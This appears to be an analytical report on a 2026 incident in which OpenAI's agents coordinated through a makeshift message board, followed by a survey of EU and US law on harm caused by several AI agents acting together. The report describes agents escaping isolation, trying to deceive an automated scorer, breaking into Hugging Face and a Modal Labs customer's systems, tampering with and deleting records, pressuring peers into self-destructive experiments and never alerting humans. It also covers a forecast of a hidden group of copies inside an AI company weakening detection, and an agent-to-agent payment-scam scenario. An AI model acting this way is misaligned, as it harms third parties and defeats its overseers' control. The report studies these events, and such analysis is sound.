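The agent PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had escaped their intended isolation, and some tampered with the records of their own runs.

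Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they thought submitting it would not be enough. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped that Hugging Face might hold clues to how it worked. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, by OpenAI's account, these efforts did not improve their scores.

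Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents read private database records and private code at Hugging Face, whose own timeline lists about 17,600 actions. They also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf later said that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and remained active until 19 July, when OpenAI began shutting the runs down.

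### How newcomers learned from the board

Agents generally found the board on their own while looking for ways to cheat. Its membership grew fastest when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. This growth differs from the branching model of contagion, in which each affected agent brings in the next ones. Agents mostly began influencing one another after they had arrived.

Newcomers found a running archive of questions, answers, warnings and files. Many messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them, but agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

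Agents passed their aims to one another, as in one handover about ten hours after the board began. A new agent announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget of computing time. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and told it that agents already knew the flag but the scorer would reject it. The new agent took over the research and adopted the mistaken belief about the scorer.

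This successor became the board's main organiser before the attack. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, sometimes through other agents. Different agents led the attack itself, notably JAN183411, the first to run programs on Hugging Face's servers. The attack slowed when the leading coordinators stopped on 12 July, but so many other agents stopped at the same moment that it is hard to tell from the slowdown how much the coordinators had mattered.

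The spread of personal mailboxes is a rare case in which the investigators could tell copying from independent invention. An agent created the first known mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. A third appeared eight hours later, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected it and decided to use the same convention. That agent learned a technique from a peer and applied it for its own purposes, a behavior that the experiments on self-copying messages had not tested. But the technique was only a way of sorting messages, so the case does not show that agents pick up manipulation in the same way.

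Agents also acted on one another's mistakes. One used the interval between two waves of computer resets to predict another, and warned the others. Some sped up their plans in response, but no wave came at the predicted time. The board could also stop an error from spreading, as when others quickly corrected a similar forecast by a different agent.

### Pressure and sacrifice

Some of the agents' experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that performed them. The successor appointed what Wijk and colleagues call recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to perform these experiments.

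KAM1196A, one of the agents asked, first agreed, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to go ahead in a message that ended "please honor commit". The agents believed that KAM1196A had lost its chance of a pass because it had already seen the flag, and that its experiment could help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget but settled on "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The investigators could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

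A second agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance. Other agents told it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The outcome of that experiment is also unknown. In a third case, an agent agreed to a test that might crash it permanently and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, its peers declared the loss permanent and told everyone else not to repeat the test.

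The pressure on the first two agents relied on a false premise. OpenAI did not check how agents had obtained their flags, so both could have passed by submitting the one they already had. The agents that pressed them seem to have made the same mistake, and nothing suggests that they meant to deceive.

The mistake also makes the sacrifices look less selfless, since agents that think they have already failed are giving up very little. For example, agent 49903 proposed one of these risky experiments, and several other agents tried it. But 49903 itself judged that it had a good chance of passing and withdrew from the experiment minutes before submitting.

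### Refusals and objections

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

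A few agents held back. One recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials.

Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One had gained access to an email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. An agent identified as 38148C, apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Such consultation could be a formality. Another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody did.

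No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. A search found three to six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Sol ran this search too, and it may have missed some cases.

### Three explanations

Persuasion is only one possible reason so many agents joined. The impossible tasks gave them all an incentive to cheat, and agents running the same model may have reached the same conclusion independently.

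These explanations lead to different predictions. If persuasion was decisive, similar agents that never saw the messages should have behaved differently. If the incentive was decisive, agents with solvable tasks should have joined less often, and telling agents how OpenAI really scored the test should have ended most of the effort. If the shared model was decisive, the same ideas should have appeared among agents that had no contact with each other, and agents running on an unrelated model should have responded differently to the same board.

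Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst list the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
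| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

On this evidence, the incentive mattered most. Three-quarters of the agents did not mention an assignment, and nearly all wanted something that might help them pass. But their stated reasons cannot rule out the board's influence, because newcomers read there that the scorer was the obstacle. Some would have read that in the ExploitGym paper anyway, but the table does not show how many.

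The incentive to cheat was probably not enough by itself. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and 30% had impossible tasks, about 6,000 had a reason to cheat, five times as many as used the board. Some of those that didn't use it may have had smaller budgets or run on less persistent models. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the board, so they could not compare them with agents that never found it. They also do not report whether agents with solvable tasks joined less often.

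There is good evidence that the shared model produced the same ideas repeatedly. OpenAI says that its change of service on 6 July erased all earlier messages, but agents were using a new board within a day of the first runs. PHASEONE10841 then started the main board without knowing that another existed. Agents evidently did not need to read about such boards in old messages to start making them.

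The agents' willingness to accept assignments may have come from training. OpenAI says that in some training and evaluation runs it lets agents delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. One of its researchers told the investigators that this kind of training could explain the behavior. OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training that might have helped settle the question. If training was responsible, the agents' decisions to join were far from independent.

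However, a shared model cannot explain the timing. Early on 11 July, 38148c first gained access to Hugging Face's files. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. A third read the post, dropped its own project, issued an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% that day, although neither their model nor their tasks had changed. Similarly, interest in 49903's experiment had faded after the morning of 9 July and revived only when the successor assigned agents to it.

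The messages therefore changed what agents did, but not necessarily by persuading them. An agent that already wanted to learn about the scorer could act on news of a way in without anyone arguing that it should. The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from the two agents that hesitated and then gave in under pressure. Both agents' reasoning changed after they heard from others, but either's might have changed without the messages. An AI system selected these episodes for the investigators, so they don't show how often such pressure worked.

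OpenAI could test whether the final appeal persuaded KAM1196A by restarting it many times from the point just before the appeal, with the message in half the runs and without it in the rest. If KAM1196A went ahead much more often in the runs with the message, the appeal persuaded it. Giving some agents the true scoring rule would test the effect of the incentive, and putting another company's model on the same board would test the effect of the shared model. The investigators could not run any of these tests on the main model after OpenAI deactivated it.

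The most plausible explanation combines all three. The impossible tasks gave the agents their aim, and their common model and training made them quick to cooperate. The agents then used messages to choose the target and the timing and to assign much of the work. Persuading reluctant agents seems to have played a smaller part, mainly in the risky experiments. The transcripts document all four steps of systemic harm by contagion, starting with exposure and ending with harm outside the network. They cannot be used to calculate a reproduction number, because many agents read the same posts and nobody measured how many agents each writer affected.

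### Motive, and how far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. They also describe the agents as generally inclined to help peers, even when the helper had nothing to gain. The agents often tried to fool automated checks but rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. The clearest exceptions were the misleading descriptions they attached to malicious files at Hugging Face.

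Cotra went further in a personal essay, comparing the incident with the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from that cheating to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside such a company. That group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

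The scale of the cooperation supports part of Cotra's argument, and so does the fact that projects continued after the agents that started them had stopped. But the agents' goal was narrow, and she herself says they were not trying hard to hide from people. *Self-sovereign AI agents* adds that they earned no money and that other people paid for every machine they used. Her forecast depends on a second jump as large as the first, and nobody can tell from the transcripts whether one is coming.

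Critics of the investigation objected mainly to its terms. Some said it should not be called independent, since OpenAI chose the questions, could remove text and decides whether to invite the same people back. Others objected that the investigators had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The investigators give 26 June as the formal start of the period, but this makes little difference because they saw almost nothing from before 7 July.

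The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice and supplied the larger set of transcripts that revealed much of the coordination. The limits on the investigation most weaken its findings about causes, because they excluded training, the earlier message boards and any experiment on the main model.

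### A private board and a public network

As on a public network, agents on the board read messages from strangers whose identity they could not check, and many acted on them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

In most other respects the board was much more favourable to cooperation than Moltbook. All its agents belonged to one company, nearly all ran on one model, and the impossible tasks gave many of them the same goal. Most could benefit from a discovery by any other agent. Moltbook's agents have many owners with different aims, and an owner may object if their agent spends a day on a stranger's project. The board's main model was also unusually persistent, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that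 persistence can amplify misaligned behaviour.

By the investigators' strict count, about 39% of the ordinary messages on the agents' board were replies addressed to or from a named agent. Such exchanges were rare on Moltbook, perhaps only because its agents had little reason to work together.

Some public networks do give agents a reason to cooperate. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says he was "not so surprised" that the agents had cooperated. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a joint project, and the agents coordinate through a shared message board. If such a project rewarded every agent for beating the same test or finding the same weakness, the agents would have much of the same incentive to cooperate, even if they had many different owners. Agents running on different models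 might be less likely to go along with one another, but nobody has tested that on a board like OpenAI's.

People who mean harm can also join a public network. The agents on OpenAI's board pressed one another because of a shared mistake. On an open forum, someone could make up a false claim, post it from several accounts and assign work to the agents that believed it. The July agents readily accepted assignments from unfamiliar names, which suggests that this could work, at least when the work appears to serve the agents' own goals.

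Later reports describe other misconduct by OpenAI's agents but add little about agents influencing one another. The security firm Asymmetric Security found that agents had collected data from 55 websites, including US government agencies' sites, and had deleted records or made them inaccessible. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the firm could not determine whether the agents meant to hide their activity or were working around the limits of a test.

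OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*. This could weaken the organisers and recruiters that directed much of the work in July. It might also lead an agent to ignore a peer's veto, such as the one that stopped the email to the researcher. It would do little to stop an agent that finds a stolen password on a board and decides on its own to use it.

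## What the law says about harm caused by several agents together

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law does not recognise it as a person. Anyone who loses money because of one has to find a person or company responsible for what it did, which is harder when several agents with different owners contributed to the loss.

Suppose agent A posts on a forum that a payment company is about to freeze its customers' accounts, and gives an address where agents can keep their owners' money safe. The claim is false. Agent B repeats it in its own words. Agent C, which belongs to someone else, reads B's post and sends $500 of its owner's cryptocurrency to the address.

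### Who could be liable

C's owner could try to recover the money from several people and companies. The rules differ by country, but the main arguments and obstacles are similar in much of Europe and the United States.

| Possible defendant | Argument for liability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A's owner | Ordered the scam or failed to supervise A | Finding the owner and proving intent or carelessness |
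| B's owner | Let B repeat a claim that nobody had checked | May owe a stranger no duty to prevent a financial loss |
| The forum | Left a known scam online or ran an insecure site | Laws that protect sites hosting other people's posts |
| The model's developer | Supplied a model that is easy to deceive | Other companies' software and the owner's settings also affected what C did |
| The maker of the agent software | Chose unsafe default settings | Often gives the software away and disclaims liability in the licence |

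The claim against A's owner is strongest if the owner ordered the scam, because that would be fraud whatever tool the owner used. If the owner gave A a harmless goal and never saw the post, C's owner would probably have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a court that would award compensation for a broken arm may award none for $500 lost through the same carelessness.

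In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the case law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. An AI agent's owner can be liable for using it carelessly, but the claimant has to prove the carelessness. The law firm AMLEGALS treats the owner as the principal for anything an agent posts, much as an employer answers for an employee, which is too simple for US law.

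C's owner could also become a defendant if the $500 belonged to a client, because the client could claim it from the owner. Similarly, AMLEGALS says that if a malicious post tricks an agent into uploading files, the agent's owner may have broken data protection law by failing to keep the files secure.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss. It exempts free, open-source software not supplied as part of a business, which might protect the makers of OpenClaw.

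C's owner would also need evidence of who wrote the posts. Few of Moltbook's registered agents had a verified owner. According to Fortune, Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to check whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systemic risk but defines it in terms of a model's capabilities, so linking agents in a network does not by itself meet the definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

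Ten thousand agents running on small models could spread a scam and cause systemic harm in the ordinary sense, even if none of those models met the EU AI Act's definition of a model with systemic risk. A model can also meet that definition while running a single agent that never contacts another. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the omnibus but did not change the schedule for these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

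The Act's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. It lists colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them among the tendencies of a model that can create systemic risk. A developer that follows the code should therefore consider how its model behaves among other agents. But the code treats this behaviour as a property of one company's model, and A, B and C in the example might run on three different models.

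The code also requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which it defines as the distortion of human beliefs or behaviour. In the example, A's message misled two programs and C's owner never read it, so the message may fall outside this definition. The Act's ban on harmful AI-based manipulation raises the same difficulty because it protects people's decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as one of nine banned practices. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act- Final Guidelines on Transparency Obligations under Article 50* explains that the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI also exists to inform individuals.

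The code also does not divide responsibility between companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four are within the developer's organisation, so none falls to the forum or the maker of the agent software.

The model rules on incident reporting have already applied to agents acting together. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

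It is unclear how far the duty covers models that are still in the laboratory. The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model. In the example, by contrast, C's model might be on the market, but its developer might never hear about the payment.

### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 imposes a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For the sensitive uses, the Commission's draft guidelines rely mainly on the provider's stated purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. A general assistant that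 happens to have access to a wallet would probably not qualify as high-risk, so C's provider would have no duty to report under Article 73.

If C did count as high-risk, its provider would have to decide whether the loss was a serious incident. The Act's definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly cause death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

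The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests that damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test fits physical damage better than financial loss. But the effect on a person's livelihood also matters under the draft, so the loss of someone's life savings might count even if the loss of $500 did not.

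The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement, meaning one that harms people in several EU countries.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argued in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026) that the draft assumes one system and one event. One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit agreement, though each algorithm may have worked as its maker intended. They also cite a cyberattack in which the attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, so no single task looked like an incident.

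The criticism is partly right, because each of the draft's examples of indirect causation involves one system making one kind of mistake. But the wording does not exclude harm with several causes. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. In the example, A's post, B's post and C's payment each meet this test. The draft also aims to align with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and a footnote quotes an OECD definition that covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events".

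The causal test works badly when several agents repeat the same claim. Suppose C pays only after three agents have endorsed the address, and five have done so. C would still have paid if any one of them had stayed silent, so under this test no single endorsement caused the loss. Persuasion could well work this way, since agents in some experiments accepted a claim only after several peers had endorsed it. In similar cases, courts sometimes ask whether each act was a substantial factor in the harm, but the draft's passage on causation contains no such rule.

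Many small losses may also go unreported. If 10,000 agents each lose $20, the total is $200,000, but a provider may hear of only a few minor complaints. The draft says the scale of harm and its ripple effects matter when judging seriousness, but a provider can assess these only if it knows what happened to other companies' customers. The rule on widespread infringements does not fully solve this, because one version of the definition requires the same operator to have committed them in at least three countries, which would not fit agents with different owners.

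Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise cumulative harm and interaction between systems, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents. Outside reports would help most with the small losses, because a researcher who studies a whole forum can see a pattern that no single provider can.

There is still no sign of how the Commission will respond. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. But after the omnibus, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Fernández Ashman and colleagues described the guidelines as legally binding from August, but such guidance only explains how the Commission interprets the Act, and the courts decide what the Act means.

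The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the reporting duty. The rules that make a system high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended timetable does not mention Article 73, but a provider has nothing to report under that article until its system legally counts as high-risk. Latvijas Banka gives the same two dates for the reporting duty.

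### When the Digital Services Act would apply

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to regulating the network itself. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from their design and use, including the spread of illegal content and harm to consumer protection. A fraudulent post that agents pass around could fall under both of these risks.

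This duty applies only to platforms the Commission has designated as very large, which requires an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. Moltbook appears to be far below this. In June 2026 it claimed 2.9 million registered agents worldwide, about 6% of the threshold even if every agent counted as an active user in the EU.

Agents probably do not count toward the threshold. The law defines a user, which it calls a recipient of the service, as a natural or legal person, and an agent is neither. Its recitals, the explanatory text at the start, allow platforms to leave bots out of their totals. An owner who uses the forum through agents arguably counts as one user, however many they run. On that basis, the 1.5 million agents registered at the end of January 2026 would represent about 17,000 users. People who only read the posts also count, so a forum might reach the threshold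 because of its human readers.

The number of human users is a poor measure of the risk from agents. A forum with 100 million agents and few human readers could stay below the threshold, although a manipulative message there could reach a huge number of agents with wallets. Once a platform is above the threshold, however, its risk assessment must consider automated exploitation of the service, including by agents, even if they do not count as users.

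An agent forum could also come under the duty if it became part of a larger platform. Facebook and Instagram are designated as very large, so Meta would probably have to assess the risks of any agent forum it built into them. The omnibus also gives the Commission power to enforce the AI Act when an AI system is embedded in such a platform. If Meta keeps Moltbook as a separate service, Facebook's users do not count toward Moltbook's total just because Meta owns both.

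Smaller forums have duties too. They must let people report illegal content, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about such content and fail to act quickly. C's owner would therefore have a much better case against a European forum if someone had reported A's post days before the payment and the forum had left it up.

### Consumer protection and Section 230 in the United States

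American law gives the forum stronger protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If C's owner sued the forum only for carrying the posts, the claim would probably fail.

Section 230 also protects users, so it might have protected B's owner if B had only reposted A's text. But B rewrote the claim, as agents often did in the experiments with chains of agents. A court would have to decide whether the new wording came from B's owner, the developer of B's model or both. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a company whose model writes the text.

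The protection does not cover what a forum's operator writes. Moltbook's operator wrote the instruction file that agents fetch, so C's owner could argue that the file led C to trust strangers' posts. A claim about a site's design may also succeed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim did not depend on what any user had posted.

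The main federal consumer protection law, the FTC Act, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The Federal Trade Commission has used this rule against companies with poor data security and could use it against a forum that exposed agents' keys. The forum's operator might reply that owners could have avoided the loss by limiting what their agents could do.

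A case based on deception is less certain, because the usual test is whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer, and A's message misled a program. C's owner cannot sue under the FTC Act, which only the government can enforce. Many states, however, have similar laws that allow private claims.

### Agents as financial actors

*Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) considers a similar case, in which an injected instruction makes an agent transfer $500 in cryptocurrency, and concludes that "probably no one" is liable under current US law. MacCleery argues that no American framework treats AI agents as financial actors, sets security standards for agents with access to bank accounts, or makes builders liable for designs that enable theft.

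Some general rules apply even though there are no special ones. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. But this may not help C's owner, because a law that lets people make binding deals through software also makes it harder for them to disown what the software did.

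Federal rules on electronic transfers limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments out of a bank account. They generally do not protect a consumer who gave someone access to the account and then regretted the payments that person made. It is unclear whether an AI agent that obeys a stranger is still acting with its owner's authority, and whether or how far these rules apply to cryptocurrency.

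MacCleery is therefore more persuasive about the practical outcome than about the law. A's owner may well be liable for fraud, but C's owner would have to find that person, perhaps abroad, and spend far more than $500 on a lawsuit. Insurance may not cover the loss either, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley want to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks. One of MacCleery's proposals, plain-language logs of everything an agent does, would at least help C's owner establish which post led to the payment.

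### Moltbook's terms of service

Moltbook tried to settle by contract who is responsible for what agents do. In March 2026, days after Meta bought the site, it replaced its five short rules with new terms. Owners agree to be "solely responsible" for their agents and for anything the agents do or fail to do, as reported in Financial Express' *How Meta's new terms of service for Moltbook*. The terms also do not guarantee that AI-generated content is accurate, and they warn against relying on it for important decisions.

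According to Financial Express, the earlier rules had leaned towards holding the agents themselves responsible, which would have left nobody to sue. SpaceMolt, a game for AI agents, still takes a similar approach. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) describe an agreement with "an individual, an AI agent, or a legal entity", although an agent has no legal capacity to make one.

If C's owner accepted Moltbook's terms, the clause gives the site a defence against a claim for the $500. The defence may be incomplete, because courts in the EU can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers, and American courts sometimes refuse to excuse gross negligence. The terms also allow owners as young as 13, and in many places a child can withdraw from a contract.

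The clause is much less useful for settling claims between owners. A's owner promised Moltbook, not C's owner, to take responsibility for A, so C's owner would normally still have to prove fraud or negligence.

The clause has even less effect on outsiders. Suppose C's owner is an accountant and the $500 belonged to a client who has never used Moltbook. The client never agreed to the clause and can sue the accountant, A's owner or Moltbook under ordinary law. Moltbook could still rely on Section 230 in its defense, but not on a promise that someone else made. At most, it might use that promise to recover from A's owner whatever it had to pay the client. Regulators are not parties to the contract either, so the clause does not limit their powers.

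The clause also assumes that each agent has an owner who accepted the terms. If A was one of the many agents without a verified owner, the terms would make its owner solely responsible but wouldn't help anyone identify that owner.

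## Why official scrutiny may reach the businesses around an agent network

When a loss passes through several agents with different owners, a regulator may find nobody on the network itself to question or fine. It may turn instead to an adjacent business, meaning a firm or line of business tied to the network by ownership, models, software, hosting, payments or customers. The argument that this will happen has three premises and a conclusion:

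1. Harm that spreads between agents has no single author.
2. The network may be small and hold little money or data.
3. Regulators already have powers over the network's owner, the developers of the agents' models, and firms such as banks whose customers use agents.
4. Regulators will therefore turn their attention to those firms.

The best test of the prediction that official scrutiny may reach the businesses around an agent network is what officials did in 2026 and the reasons they gave. Their steps differ a good deal in weight. In a formal action, an authority uses a legal power, for example to open an investigation or issue a finding. In an information request, it asks a firm for answers without accusing it of anything. In a warning, it describes a risk or gives advice that nobody has to follow. A prediction is only what someone expects to happen.

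### How well the premises hold

No single party causes the harm in cases like the payment scam, where one agent repeats another's false claim to a third. But some of the best-documented failures involved an easily identified company. Moltbook's operator left its database open, and OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An authority could question either company without first working out which agent had influenced which.

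Moltbook had been a small independent site for only about six weeks when Meta announced its purchase on 10 March 2026. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that the site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents by then. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only about 4% of that number as having ever posted.

A network's size matters to regulators partly because fines often depend on revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a company that earns $1 million a year from a forum could be fined at most $60,000, and one that earns $200 billion up to $12 billion. But a site with little revenue can still hold valuable data. Moltbook's leak exposed agents' keys and owners' email addresses, which gave data protection authorities a reason to investigate the site itself.

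No formal action over Moltbook appears to have become public, before or after the purchase. This gives the argument little support, because officials may have investigated privately or had other priorities.

Regulators have powers over adjacent businesses, but each power covers a particular subject. A competition authority can investigate whether Meta shuts out rivals, but not whether one agent misled another. Bank supervisors have more freedom, since they examine banks regularly and can ask about almost any risk a bank faces, but they have no authority over the forum or software that a bank's customer installs at home.

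Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Regulators might do nothing, or they might investigate large companies because of those companies' own products. The date and subject of an inquiry can help show why it was opened. An incident cannot have prompted an inquiry that began before it, and an inquiry into how one company's product affected its users could happen even if agents did not influence one another.

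### Meta and its other businesses

Meta did not disclose what it paid for Moltbook. It hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah as saying that their team's work "establishes a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

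Shah spoke as if the registry already existed, but three months later only about 7% of Moltbook's registered agents had a verified owner, so the registry was still largely a plan. If Meta completes it, authorities could more easily find out who was behind a harmful post by asking Meta who owns the agent. Meta might also receive requests about harm on other sites if those sites came to rely on its registry.

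Meta also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it said the purchase would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". For example, agents might answer posts on Facebook, or a shop's agent might bargain with a customer's agent on WhatsApp. An agent that chooses products for its owner might read advertisements, which would give advertisers a reason to write text that persuades agents. Each of these uses would bring contact between agents into a business that regulators already watch closely.

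The cases against Meta so far are about other matters.

| Authority and date | Kind | Subject | About agent networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and Italy's competition authority, 2025 | Formal action | Access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants | No |
| China's commerce ministry, January 2026 | Formal action | Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus | No |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority, 30 October 2026 | Formal action | Terms that Meta imposes on businesses | No |
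| Montana and other US states, November 2026 | Formal action | Personal data exposed by Meta's Muse agent | No |
| European Commission, 3 December 2026 | Formal action (preliminary finding) | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | No |

In the WhatsApp cases, the authorities are asking whether Meta abused its market position by changing its terms to keep other companies' general-purpose assistants off the service. The cases concern assistants that talk to people, not agents that message one another. A decision against Meta could still eventually increase contact between agents, because more companies' assistants would share one messaging service.

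Manus makes an agent that carries out tasks such as research. Its founders started the business in China and later moved it to Singapore. The Chinese ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. It could have asked the same questions about an industrial software company.

The British case is even less related to agent networks. Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026) reports that the terms could let Meta collect content from businesses' and publishers' websites and use it for its AI features. The CMA has made no finding.

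The Montana case does concern an agent. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), an article on an AI news blog, the states are responding to reports that Muse profiled its users and showed some of them other people's bank balances. An agent can do this without contacting any other agent, so Meta's agents can attract investigators even when Moltbook is not involved.

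The scam-advertising case offers the most useful precedent. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not properly assess the danger of distributing such advertisements, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads*. Officials could make a similar complaint about a very large platform that let agents read fraudulent posts without considering what the agents might do. But the scams were aimed at people, using AI-generated images of public figures to lead them to websites that asked for payment details. The Commission also opened its investigation in April 2024, long before Moltbook existed.

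### Model developers

In September 2026, US Senator Josh Hawley began looking into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. His inquiry is closest to an information request, since a senator can seek documents and testimony but cannot fine a company.

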